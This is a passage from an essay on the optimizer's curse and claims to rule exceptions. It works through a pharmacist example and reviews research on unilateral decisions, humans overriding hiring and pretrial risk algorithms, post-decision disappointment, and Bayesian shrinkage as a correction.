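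Asking more pharmacists raises the chance of a wrongful supply only if their errors are at least partly independent. If a forged prescription misleads every pharmacist in exactly the same way, the chance is 16% whether one is asked or five. Pharmacists who see the same photograph and hear the same story will share some of their error but not all of it. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the chance is 41% with five pharmacists and 65% with twenty. These figures are lower than the 58% and 97% for independent errors, but still far above the 16% for one pharmacist.

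The last condition is that each person acts on her own estimate without allowing for what the others think. This is easily met in practice, because a patient has no reason to mention the four pharmacists who turned him down. A pharmacist who knew about their refusals would have evidence that her own estimate leaves out.

### Rabbits, a bomb design and a physicist's secret

Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples, with varying confidence, and consider the introduction of rabbits to Australia the clearest. According to the paper, the country had virtually no wild rabbits in 1859, although many people could have introduced them. That year a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two sent from England, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

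The outcome was bad, but the case fits the model less well than it first appears, because many other people also brought in rabbits. Five rabbits arrived with the first British fleet in 1788, and people imported rabbits at least 90 more times over the next 70 years, according to the news outlet KVIA. A genetic study by Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, traced the invasion to Austin's animals. The earlier rabbits had failed to spread, and Alves and colleagues think Austin's were probably better suited to the Australian environment because they had wild ancestors.

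So the value of the act did depend on who performed it, or at least on whose rabbits they were. Austin also seems to have done what dozens of others had already done, with a much worse result, so he doesn't look like one optimist among many people who had considered the idea and rejected it. The case does show the danger of leaving many people free to try something when one bad attempt is enough to cause the harm, but it is weak evidence that the person responsible had the highest estimate of the act's value.

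The second example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about the Cold War. They worked out the design and published it in 1979, arguing that the benefits outweighed the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether publishing it was a mistake.

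Even if it was, random error might not explain it. The model assumes that everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about the facts. The four governments had their own reasons to keep the secret, and the magazine openly opposed secrecy, so they may have wanted different things.

Bostrom and colleagues are equally cautious about the case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium atoms might start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody, and other scientists may well have done the same. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and shared the idea with colleagues. In Bostrom and colleagues' account, his sharing it set off the British bomb project.

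Rotblat later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Both errors made speaking up look better than it was, as the model would predict for someone who acts. *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, records that he left the American bomb program in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany was not close to a bomb. According to the magazine CERN Courier, the circumstances of his departure were far more complicated than his own account of them.

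But Rotblat's decision to speak up probably did not determine by itself whether the work began. Rotblat (1985) recalls taking his plan to the physicist James Chadwick, who only grunted and gave no sign of whether he had already thought of it. Rotblat later learned that other scientists in Britain had thought of the same idea, some for similar reasons. If he had kept quiet, one of them might well have started the work.

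News reporting may fit the model better than any of these famous cases. Several newspapers may learn the name of a murder suspect whom the police have not yet charged. Publishing the name might serve the public, but it could also prejudice a trial. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the name comes out if just one newspaper decides that the benefit outweighs the harm, so the more journalists know it, the more likely it is to be published. The information is the same for every newspaper, and publishing it has much the same effect whoever goes first. But newspapers also compete for readers, which the model leaves out.

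### When one person can block something good

The same problem arises in reverse when an act needs everyone's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would release only if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed in the underworld. A modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying it would hinder peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests instead of honest disagreement about what is best.

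In these cases the most pessimistic person decides, and the probabilities are the same when the sign of the exception's value is reversed. If an exception worth +1 needs the approval of five pharmacists, at least one of them will wrongly block it 58% of the time. With twenty pharmacists, the figure is 97%.

A person who claims an exception can also block a group's action. If a treaty takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it, a government that sincerely judges its own case to be special can stop the whole agreement.

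*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares the two situations for two people who judge projects imperfectly and can tell each other only whether they approve. Either person can accept a project in what the paper calls a polyarchy, while both must approve it in a hierarchy. The polyarchy accepts more bad projects and the hierarchy rejects more good ones. With the pharmacists' error rates, letting either of two people approve a request would grant 97% of requests worth +1, but also 29% of those worth −1. Requiring both to approve would grant only 3% of the bad requests, but also only 71% of the good ones.

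One approval should be enough if the requests the two pharmacists disagree about are worth granting on average. Otherwise, both should have to approve. Suppose every request is worth either +1 or −1. The pharmacists are then equally likely to misjudge a good request and a bad one, so one approval should be enough only if the average request is worth granting. Under a good rule, the average request isn't worth granting, so requiring both approvals does better.

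*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to groups of any size. The members share the same goals but judge differently because they have different, incomplete information. If the number of approvals needed stays fixed while the group grows, the group becomes more likely to accept any project, good or bad. A rule that lets any one person make an exception can therefore become looser as more people join, even if nobody changes the rule.

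### When many people each judge many cases

The two selection effects often occur together. The three oil engineers had already seen this in their own industry, where many companies bid on many tracts. They reasoned that a company tends to win the tracts it overvalues and lose the ones it undervalues, so its estimates for the tracts it wins tend to be too high. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later paper, quotes their reasoning and supports their claim with a formal model.

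The 1,000 patients' requests again have an average value of −1, and the true values and errors have the same spread as before ($\tau = \sigma = 1$). This time, a patient who is refused tries another pharmacist, up to five in all, and the pharmacists' errors are independent.

| | One pharmacist | Up to five pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| Patients supplied | 240 | 551 |
| Real exceptions among them (out of 159) | 108 | 157 |
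| Patients wrongly supplied | 132 | 394 |
| Supplier's average estimate | +0.83 | +0.72 |
| Average true value | −0.08 | −0.40 |
| Total effect | −20 | −220 |

Almost every patient who should get the drug now gets it, but so do three times as many who should not. The total harm is eleven times as large. The pharmacists who supply these patients would notice nothing unusual, because their estimates are slightly lower on average than a lone pharmacist's. But they overrate the patients by about 1.1 on average, compared with 0.9 for the pharmacist working alone.

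Each claim has been selected in two ways. The pharmacist picked out this patient from all those she saw, and the patient kept asking until he found a pharmacist who thought well enough of his request. She knows about the first selection, at least in principle, but she can't see the second unless someone tells her how many other pharmacists he asked.

The harm is smaller when the rule is weaker. If the average request is worth 0, one pharmacist does 282 units of good over the year. When patients can ask up to five, the pharmacists together grant 833 of the 1,000 requests and do 211 units of good. The exceptions are still worthwhile overall, but the extra chances to get a yes reduce the total benefit. Both examples exaggerate the difference, because real patients don't all ask five pharmacists and real pharmacists make some of the same errors. On the other hand, the examples leave out the possibility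 that the people who keep asking have the weakest cases.

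## What evidence shows that selection alone inflates such claims?

The pharmacist who judged 1,000 requests overrated the exceptions she picked by about 0.9 on average, although her estimates were right on average over all 1,000. Suppose an equally skilled colleague wants to say yes and unknowingly adds 0.5 to every estimate. He overrates his exceptions by about 1.2. Anyone who checks only the exceptions will conclude that both pharmacists are biased and that he is somewhat worse. Someone who also checks the estimates for the patients they refused will find that, over all patients, her errors average zero and his average 0.5.

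Evidence that selection alone inflates these claims has to show that people's estimates are accurate on average across everything they judge, but too high for the options they choose. The optimizer's curse guarantees this overestimate only for people who take unbiased estimates at face value. A pharmacist who moved each estimate toward the average case before deciding could be accurate on average both for all her patients and for those she treats as exceptions. Whether people make this adjustment is a question about psychology that can't be settled mathematically.

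Someone might judge every option fairly, choose one, and then raise her estimate of it to feel better about the choice. As with selection alone, her estimates would be accurate for options judged singly and too high for the chosen one. To rule this out, researchers need the estimates she made before choosing.

### Experiments on choosing

*Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, reports four experiments with students and managers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, participants estimated house prices, job candidates' scores, or the money in jars. Their estimates were generally unbiased when they judged options independently, but they significantly overestimated the option they thought most valuable in a set.

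*Curb Your Enthusiasm*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes a task in which people read listing sheets from recent home sales, chose the house they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. The researchers compared these estimates with estimates for single houses assigned at random. People overestimated the prices of the houses they had chosen. They probably had no reason to want a stranger's house to have sold for more, except to have chosen correctly.

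In a later experiment, people overestimated the houses they would choose before they had chosen them. This result is the most useful for telling selection apart from motive, because people can't be justifying a choice they haven't made yet.

Tong and colleagues also found more overestimation when the true values were close together, when people were less certain of them, and when there were more options. The theory predicts all three results. The first is weaker evidence, since people may also feel a greater need to justify a close decision. But it is less obvious why a wish to feel good about a choice would produce all three.

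Feiler and Tong (2022), in *From Noise to Bias*, applied the idea to business decisions with a model and five experiments. Participants selected a new product, forecast its demand, and made decisions about its production. Their forecasts were unbiased for products considered in isolation but too high for the products they chose to launch.

Feiler and Tong trace the error both to information that predicts a product's demand imperfectly and to people misreading that information, sometimes too favorably and sometimes not favorably enough. To test the effect of misreading, they made the information more complicated without changing what an ideal reasoner would conclude from it. People's forecasts became noisier, and they overestimated their chosen products by more. If the same holds for pharmacists, a request that comes with a long story and several conflicting documents will tend to produce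 larger overestimates than a simple request with equally good evidence.

A second, independent forecast of the chosen product greatly reduced the overestimate, even when both forecasters had the same information. The second forecaster couldn't correct errors in that information. But her forecast hadn't influenced the choice of product, so any misreading of hers was as likely to be unfavorable as favorable.

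Feiler and Tong also found that, under certain conditions, a firm can earn more by launching a product at random than by letting people choose one. This can happen even though noisy estimates usually beat chance at picking products, because people also decide how much to produce, and an inflated forecast leads them to produce too much.

Suppose that five products would each sell 100 units, and that forecasts of their sales have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20. A manager who launches the product with the highest forecast, and makes as many units as forecast, will make about 123 on average. If she picks at random, she will make 100 on average, sometimes too many and sometimes too few. Since the products sell equally well, choosing by forecast doesn't increase sales, and picking at random is more profitable as long as a unit costs more than about a third of its selling price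 to make. If the products differed enough, choosing by forecast would be more profitable. Similarly, a pharmacist who thinks too well of a request may supply a month's medicine when she could justify at most a night's.

These experiments are good evidence that people fail to allow for selection, at least in tasks like these. However, they mostly involve choosing the best of several options, while a pharmacist usually judges whether a single request is good enough. Failing to allow for error would inflate her estimates too, but the experiments support this less directly.

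### How much of the disappointment is selection?

Laboratory tasks can use options whose values the researchers know. Outside the laboratory, estimates may be both biased and selected, and usually nobody learns what the rejected options would have been worth.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, found a way to separate systematic bias from selection bias in real decisions. They define systematic bias as the part of the expected disappointment that would disappear if every estimate were first corrected to be right on average, and selection bias as the part that would remain.

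One study covered 5,610 highway projects for which California's transportation department chose contractors between 2000 and 2014. Contractors submitted sealed bids, and the department normally took the lowest. Each bid served as an estimate of what the department would end up paying, so a favorable error means a bid that is too low. The winning bids totaled \$24.88 billion, but the department paid \$27.65 billion, an overrun of \$2.77 billion, or 11%.

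The department received about six bids per project on average, but 131 projects attracted only one. The department could not pick the lowest of several bids on those projects, so any average gap between the bid and the final cost had to be systematic. From these projects, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö estimated that bids needed to be about 2.7% higher to match final costs on average, and that they contained random errors of roughly 13%. They assumed that bids on the other projects had the same kinds of error, and calculated how much of the overrun came from repeatedly taking the lowest bid.

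| Source of the overrun | Amount | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic bias | \$0.67 billion | 24% | 0–45% |
| Selection | \$1.85 billion | 67% | 49–82% |
| Unexplained | \$0.25 billion | 9% | 3–20% |

The intervals are wide, and on these figures there might be no systematic bias. But even at the low end of its interval, selection accounts for about half of the overrun. People in the field usually explain overruns by optimism or deliberate underbidding instead.

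The estimate depends heavily on those 131 projects, which are only about 2% of the total and may not be typical. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also assume that the errors in different bids on a project are independent, which seems doubtful because all the contractors price the same list of materials, using quantities estimated by the department's engineers. If the engineers underestimate the asphalt, every bid will be too low. Shared errors reduce the effect of selection, so selection's true share may be smaller than 67%, although similarities between the contractors' true costs would raise it.

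The 67% can't be assumed to hold for other decisions either. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an example in which the options are all equally good and every estimate is too high by half a standard deviation. Selection contributes nothing to the disappointment when there is one option, but accounts for about 75% of it when there are ten. The share would also be smaller among people who more strongly want a particular answer, as pharmacists under pressure from a regular customer may.

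Someone who looks only at the chosen options can mistake the effect of selection for systematic bias. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated 100 decisions in which systematic bias caused 44% of the total disappointment, but an ordinary statistical analysis of the chosen options alone attributed 100% to bias. In another simulation, six business units of a company competed for resources. One unit's estimates were unbiased but noisy, and the same kind of analysis ranked it as the third most biased.

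An official whose waivers keep turning out badly could be in that unit's position. A supervisor who reviews only the waivers may decide that the official is soft-hearted or dishonest, when the real problem is that he has poor information and takes his estimates at face value. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö similarly argue that if most of the disappointment comes from selection, penalties for forecasters whose estimates are biased are likely to be "ineffective at best and demoralizing at worst".

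### Does the act of deciding raise confidence?

An honest person might also overrate an exception for reasons other than selection. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, argue that people become overconfident while they decide. Once someone leans toward one option, she reads new information as more favorable to it than it is. This makes her more confident, so she reads the next piece of information more favorably still.

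Boyle and colleagues gave entrepreneurs in Korea and the United States a hypothetical business venture to accept or reject. Each entrepreneur read an introduction and then four pieces of information, on distribution, market size, production and promotion. The researchers wrote and pretested each piece so that it favored neither decision overall. After each piece, the entrepreneurs rated how attractive it made the venture and how likely they were to commit.

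The information was neutral, but participants read it as supporting whichever decision they already favored. The average distortion was 1.43 out of a maximum of 4. Average confidence rose from 31 to 53 on a 100-point scale during the decision, and people who distorted the information more tended to become more confident. Where the researchers asked entrepreneurs to rate their own bias, the ratings were unrelated to how much they had distorted the information.

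The researchers excluded 31 people and analyzed the remaining 68. Twelve of those excluded were entrepreneurs who were already completely certain after the introduction. Their confidence could have fallen but not risen, so leaving them out probably makes the average rise look larger. Twenty of the 68 made a final decision that conflicted with the preference they had just expressed. The entrepreneurs reported how sure they were, not how much they expected the venture to earn, so the study doesn't directly measure whether they overestimated the benefit.

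Still, the proposed mechanism is a serious rival to selection because the two are hard to tell apart with the obvious tests. It starts before the final choice, so it could contribute to the overestimates Tong and colleagues found at that stage. It also favors whichever option is ahead, including refusal. If first impressions lean toward dispensing about as often as toward refusing, the distorted estimates could be correct on average across all patients but still too high for the patients the pharmacist supplies.

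One way to separate selection from distortion would be to have people estimate every option without expecting to choose one, then examine the options with the highest estimates. Selection should inflate those estimates too, but distortion should not, because it requires a favorite. For now, selection directly explains the effects of more options and more complicated information in the choice experiments, while distortion would need a further assumption to explain them.

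The two may also make each other worse. Suppose a patient's manner gives the pharmacist too good a first impression, and she then reads his medical history, old prescription and explanation too favorably. These separate pieces of evidence should have helped correct her first error, but her reading of them repeats it. She makes the opposite error with a patient who gives a bad first impression. Her estimates therefore vary more, and noisier estimates lead to more overestimation among the requests she picks out.

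Another possible explanation is that choosing gives people an illusion of control, so they expect better results from what they chose themselves. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected to find a robust effect of this kind, but concluded that choice doesn't seem to cause such an illusion. Their finding removes that explanation, but doesn't bear on the distortion of information.

### People who overrule a formula

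Decisions to overrule a formula are the closest thing to exception claims in the field data. Someone with the authority to depart from a recommendation based on a test or risk score does so because they think the case is different, and researchers later see the outcome.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. The firms introduced a test that rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers saw the rating and could ignore it. The data from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

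The test helped predict how long workers would stay. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, greens had stayed 12 days longer on average than yellows, who had stayed 18 days longer than reds. These differences are large, since half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. They mattered to the firms, which paid for weeks of training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. If managers did this only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers. Instead, their workers left sooner, even among managers whose applicants had similar scores. In the firms with data on output per hour, there was no sign that exceptions went with higher productivity, so the managers were apparently not giving up long service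 for better work.

Hoffman and colleagues discuss weaknesses in the comparison. They could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would appear to have made an exception. Managers may also have made more exceptions when the green applicants happened to be weak. Hoffman and colleagues try to limit both problems, and conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

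Honest managers with noisy judgment could produce the same pattern. A manager who interviews carelessly would find more applicants who seem better than their scores and would be right about fewer of them. Similarly, the pharmacist made more and worse exceptions when her information was poor.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found a harsher result for judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The data come from one American city between October 2016 and March 2020 (National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*). An algorithm gave judges a score for each defendant's risk of misconduct and a recommendation about release. Researchers can't observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to deal with the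 missing outcomes.

They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of the judges overruled it no more accurately than chance. Selection alone doesn't easily explain this, because it still leaves the chosen cases better than a random draw. A judge who does no better than chance must have almost no useful information beyond the score, or a bias that cancels out what he does know.

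The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overruled it. In any group this size some judges will do well by luck, but Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that the successful ones were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. This is the best evidence in these studies that some people can recognize exceptions. It also suggests that the other judges went wrong partly by overreacting to such events, a flaw in judgment that would cause errors even without selection.

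Some overrides of supervision recommendations in parole also seem to have helped. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied parole officers who could depart from the supervision level an algorithm recommended. When officers chose stricter supervision, reoffending consistently fell. But closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone, so this doesn't prove that the officers picked the right people. Nor does it show whether the reduction was worth the extra cost and the parolees' loss of freedom.

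Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that risk scores influenced how long judges sent people to prison, but found no robust evidence that reoffending declined. It attributes this at least partly to how judges used their discretion. The evidence is more encouraging in business, where experts often adjust statistical forecasts by hand, for example when planning stock or production. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite research by Fildes and co-authors to support the view that good adjustments can make these forecasts more accurate.

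### What the field studies leave open

The studies of overrides record what people decided and what happened afterward, but not how much good each person expected an override to do, so nobody can check whether those expectations were accurate overall but too high in the cases where people overrode the rule. A bad override could come from selection, a wish to help a particular applicant, or ignorance.

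It could also come from a private aim that the researchers did not measure. Hoffman and colleagues mention a case study of elite professional firms in which shared leisure activities were among the most important influences on hiring. A manager who hires people he would enjoy working with may have estimated accurately how long they would stay, but not cared. A judge who releases a defendant to let him keep his job may knowingly accept a higher risk of misconduct.

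None of these studies directly tests a claim that a legal or moral rule should not apply. The managers and judges broke no rule, because they were free to depart from the recommendation. A hiring test is advice about one applicant, whereas a rule against dispensing without a prescription also lets doctors, patients and other pharmacists rely on what a pharmacist will do. The value of breaking such a rule is also much harder to measure than how many days a worker stays in a job.

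Researchers could still test this directly by collecting old requests whose consequences are well documented and hiding the outcomes from pharmacists. The pharmacists would estimate the net benefit of dispensing in each case, then say which requests deserved an exception. If their estimates were right on average over all the requests but too high for the exceptions, they would be making the same mistake as the people who guessed house prices. If their estimates were also too high for the requests they would refuse, a general bias toward dispensing would be part of the explanation.

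## How much should the estimated benefit be discounted?

The pharmacist's exceptions did harm as a group because she took her estimates at face value. She could deduct a fixed amount from every estimate before deciding, but that would penalize well-documented requests as heavily as doubtful ones. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction instead, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". It combines the estimate with the prior and gives the estimate less weight the noisier it is. When the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

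$$\hat{\mu} = m + k\,(V - m), \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The correction starts from $m$, the value of a typical case, and adds a fraction $k$ of $V - m$, the amount by which this case looks better than typical. Statisticians use the term shrinkage for moving an estimate toward the prior mean, which here is $m$.

The share $k$ depends on how much cases really differ compared with how much the judge errs. It is close to one for an accurate judge and close to zero for one who is mostly guessing. Someone who can only guess should treat every case as typical, which means following the rule if the rule is good.

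The correction moves an estimate toward $m$ rather than toward zero, so it can change the estimate's sign. The pharmacist's exceptions had an average estimated benefit of +0.83, which the correction reduces to −0.08.

### The pharmacist's year after the correction

With a prior mean of −1 and both standard deviations equal to 1, $k$ is one half. A request that she estimates at +0.5 is worth −0.25 on average, and one that she estimates at +2 is worth +0.5. The corrected estimate is positive only when $V$ is above 1.

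She now makes 79 exceptions per 1,000 requests instead of 240. About two thirds of them are right, compared with 45% before, but she also turns down more requests that deserve an exception. For the 79 exceptions, her uncorrected estimates average +1.64, while her corrected estimates and the true values both average +0.32.

The table gives the total benefit per 100 requests for four ways of deciding. The true values have a standard deviation of 1 throughout.

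| Prior mean ($m$) | Typical error ($\sigma$) | Estimate needed after the discount | Face value | Never departing | Discounted | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +5.4 | 0 | +5.9 | +8.3 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −2.0 | 0 | +2.5 | +8.3 |
| −1 | 3 | 9 | −25.6 | 0 | +0.01 | +8.3 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +8.4 | 0 | +10.0 | +19.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +28.2 | 0 | +28.2 | +39.9 |

In the original example (the second row), a pharmacist who never departs from the rule does better than one who trusts her estimates. If her typical error falls below about 0.88, trusting her estimates does better. Discounting the estimates is never worse than either approach, as long as her prior is correct.

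When the prior mean is zero, the discount changes how much benefit she should expect from an exception but not whether she should make it. If the rule were bad, with a prior mean of +0.5, she should make an exception even if her estimate were slightly negative.

The third column comes from setting the corrected estimate to zero. An exception is worth making only if

$$V > -m\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

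so under a good rule, doubling the typical error quadruples the estimate she needs. With an error of 3 she would need an estimate above 9, and fewer than one request in 1,000 would reach it. Moore's advice never to break a rule is almost right there, but in the first row it would throw away most of the available benefit. Hurd could accept the discount too. It gives the rule no weight of its own, since the prior is only evidence about what departing would achieve.

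### Why the disappointment goes away

The web essay *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that someone who decides by corrected estimates has nothing to be disappointed about on average. The corrected estimate is the average true value of all the cases that would have produced the same evidence, or $\hat{\mu} = E[\mu \mid V]$. Let $c$ be whichever case she picks after seeing the estimates. Then

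$$E[\mu_c - \hat{\mu}_c] = E\big[\,E[\mu_c \mid V] - \hat{\mu}_c\,\big] = 0$$

Her choice depends only on the estimates, so for any given set of estimates, the true value of the chosen case equals its corrected estimate on average. This holds no matter how many cases she chose from or how eager she was to find a good one.

The essay adds that the correction also leads to better choices, a result it says Smith and Winkler did not explicitly address. On average, the true value of any case she picks equals its corrected estimate, so she does best by picking the case with the highest corrected estimate. Picking by the raw estimates can do equally well, but never better.

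If every estimate has the same typical error and the same prior, shrinkage keeps the cases in their original order. It can change the order when some cases are better documented than others. Suppose one patient has full medical records, so the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the pharmacist puts his request at +1.5. Another has only a photograph and a story, so the standard deviation is 2, and she puts his request at +3. She should believe four fifths of the first patient's advantage over the typical request, but only one fifth of the second's.

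$$-1 + 0.8 \times 2.5 = +1.0 \qquad\qquad -1 + 0.2 \times 4 = -0.2$$

She should refuse the second request even though it looked twice as good. Discounting uncertain estimates more heavily counters the problem that uncertain cases get through more often. It also gives her a reason to look for better records before deciding, since they could justify an exception by reducing the discount, even if her estimate didn't rise.

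She can avoid disappointment without a prior if she has two independent sets of evidence about each patient, by picking exceptions using one set and predicting their value using the other. Feiler and Tong's second forecasts of the chosen products worked the same way. But she then chooses the exceptions using only half the evidence. If each half has twice the error variance of the whole, and she takes the first half at face value, her exceptions do 8.7 units of harm per 100 requests instead of 2.0. She would correctly predict from the second half that they do harm on average. If she also used that half to decide which patients to supply, she would be selecting on it too, and would need a third set to predict the exceptions' value.

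### Getting the prior from the cases themselves

The pharmacist can estimate much of what she needs to know about the prior from her own records, as long as they include the requests she refused. Her errors average zero, so the average of all 1,000 estimates should be close to the prior mean $m$, which is −1 here. The variance of the estimates should be close to $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, so if she knows how large her errors usually are, she can subtract $\sigma^2$ to estimate $\tau^2$. Here the estimates have a variance of about 2, and subtracting 1 leaves about 1.

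This approach, called empirical Bayes, works well with 1,000 requests. Her figure for the average will then typically be off by less than 0.05. With ten requests it will typically be off by about 0.45, and her figure for $\tau^2$ could easily be zero or two. She also can't tell from the spread of the estimates alone how much of that spread is error. She could judge some old requests again without looking at her first answers, but that would not reveal mistakes she makes both times.

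A hierarchical model deals with small samples by putting a further prior on $m$ itself. Smith and Winkler's version shrinks each estimate toward a weighted average of the mean she expected beforehand and the mean of her past estimates. Suppose she expected a mean of −1, give or take 1, and her last 20 estimates average −2. The average of her past estimates gets about ten elevenths of the weight, so the prior mean becomes about −1.9. A new request that she estimates at +2 is then worth about +0.1, rather than the +0.5 it would have been worth before.

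In a blog post of July 2026, the statistician Andrew Gelman compared Smith and Winkler's article with one that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu had published independently in 2007. Smith and Winkler consider one choice among many options, while Rogard, Lu and Gelman consider many separate choices between two options, which is closer to what the pharmacist faces over a year. Rogard, Lu and Gelman tried both hierarchical Bayesian analysis and a parametric bootstrap, which simulates data from a fitted model to estimate how large the usual procedure's error is.

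Gelman says that the curse in his problem is that a naive estimate of the decisions' total value is too high, not that the decisions are bad. The same is true for the pharmacist when the prior mean is zero, but when it is −1 her decisions are worse too.

Technology companies now apply these methods on a large scale. They test thousands of product changes on randomly chosen users, launch the ones that seem to work, and add up the estimated gains. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Meta. It uses past experiments to estimate the spread of true effects, and usually sets the prior mean at zero because most changes do very little.

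Their concern is that ordinary shrinkage takes the same share from every result of a given precision, so a spectacular success loses the most. Their hybrid method treats a result far from the prior mean as a sign that the true effects may vary more than expected. In the notation used here, it replaces $\tau^2$ in the formula for $k$ with

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left[(V - m)^2 + \tau^2\right]$$

The hybrid method therefore discounts large estimates less. If the pharmacist estimated a request's value at +4, ordinary shrinkage would reduce it to +1.5, but the hybrid method would reduce it only to about +3.3. The hybrid discount approaches zero as estimates get further from the prior mean.

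Whether that is an improvement depends on how common extreme cases are. In simulations by Mudd and colleagues, ordinary shrinkage was best when the prior was exactly right. When extreme true effects were more common than the prior allowed, it could do worse than taking results at face value, while the hybrid method still did better. They also compared the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Ordinary shrinkage predicted the repeat result with 12% less error than the face-value estimate, and the hybrid method with 21% less. The repeat results also contain errors, and all the data come from the company that built the method, but this is a fair test of whether shrinkage helps outside a simulation.

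People who claim exceptions would probably like the hybrid method, because they often believe their case is extraordinary. It would suit a pharmacy where a few patients have run out of insulin and most other requests are weak. But it would be dangerous for poorly documented requests if the true values followed a bell curve, as they do in the pharmacist's year. With a typical error of 3, a request she estimates at +5 is worth −0.4 on average, but the hybrid method would value it at about +2.

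### What a file of approved exceptions can't show

Many organizations use a simpler correction called reference class forecasting. They look up similar past projects, find that the estimates were, say, 10% too high on average, and take 10% off the new estimate. The UK Department for Transport has used this method to appraise the cost and duration of large projects. But according to *Naive Calibration*, the records may cover only approved projects, so the 10% may come from selection instead of bias.

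The paper's main example is the entrepreneur who learns only from the projects she accepted. Her possible projects return anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Each estimate is either exactly right or an unrelated random number. Suppose a project costs 0.4 and half of the estimates are right. The average project returns 0.5, more than it costs, so she should accept projects with estimates somewhat below their cost, down to 0.3. Instead, she relies on her records and deducts more and more from each new estimate. By the paper's formulas, she settles on a deduction of 0.13 and accepts only projects with estimates above 0.53. Her average profit per project offered is then 0.109, which is less than the 0.120 she would have made by trusting the estimates and the 0.1225 she would have made by discounting them properly.

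If the pharmacist keeps deducting the average overestimate in her file of granted requests, she ends up refusing everything below about 1.56, when the right threshold is 1. She gains 2.0 units per 100 requests, slightly less than with the proper discount but much better than the loss she made by taking estimates at face value. Under the weaker rule, with a prior mean of zero, the same habit reduces her gain from 28.2 to 23.4. *Naive Calibration* suggests that the same mechanism may explain why firms often demand returns on new investments well above what their capital costs.

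She goes wrong because the file leaves out the refused requests and because she deducts the same amount from every estimate. Correcting either would help. She can seldom find out what the refused requests were worth, but she could group the granted ones by the size of her estimate. Those she had estimated near +1 would turn out to be worth about 0, and those near +2 about +0.5, and she could work out the right threshold from this pattern. A supervisor can do the same with an official's waivers, but needs many of them, and the file holds no evidence about requests whose estimated benefit was too low for the official to grant them.

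### Does someone with the right prior need to correct for selection?

Grouping by the size of the estimate works because a Bayesian analysis does not need to adjust for how the estimate was selected. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed this out in 1994 (the abstract of his paper is reprinted in Senn 2013, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*), and many statisticians find it uncomfortable. In classical statistics, someone who tests ten drugs and reports the best must adjust for having picked it. The Bayesian conclusion already takes account of all the data, so it is the same whether the analyst chose the drug in advance or because its result was the highest.

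Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked this by simulating groups of ten drugs. In half of the runs he picked a drug at random, and in the other half the one with the highest measured effect. The formula implied that one fifth of a drug's apparent advantage was real. In the simulation, the real share was 0.19 for the randomly picked drugs and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measured effects, but a given measured effect predicted about the same true effect however the drug was picked.

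So a pharmacist who has already shrunk an estimate from +2 to +0.5 should not reduce it again just because it was the highest of 1,000. Shrinking the estimate fully corrects for choosing among patients, so another discount for the optimizer's curse would correct for the same error twice.

Senn's explanation, in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012), is that a prior contains far more information than people realize. Assuming that true values follow a bell curve with a known mean and spread is like having already seen the true values of thousands of cases. When he drew samples from such a curve, even 1,000 draws gave only a fair picture of it. Nine other measurements add almost nothing to that much knowledge. Senn calls a prior "infinitely informative" about itself, even though it can be vague about the case at hand.

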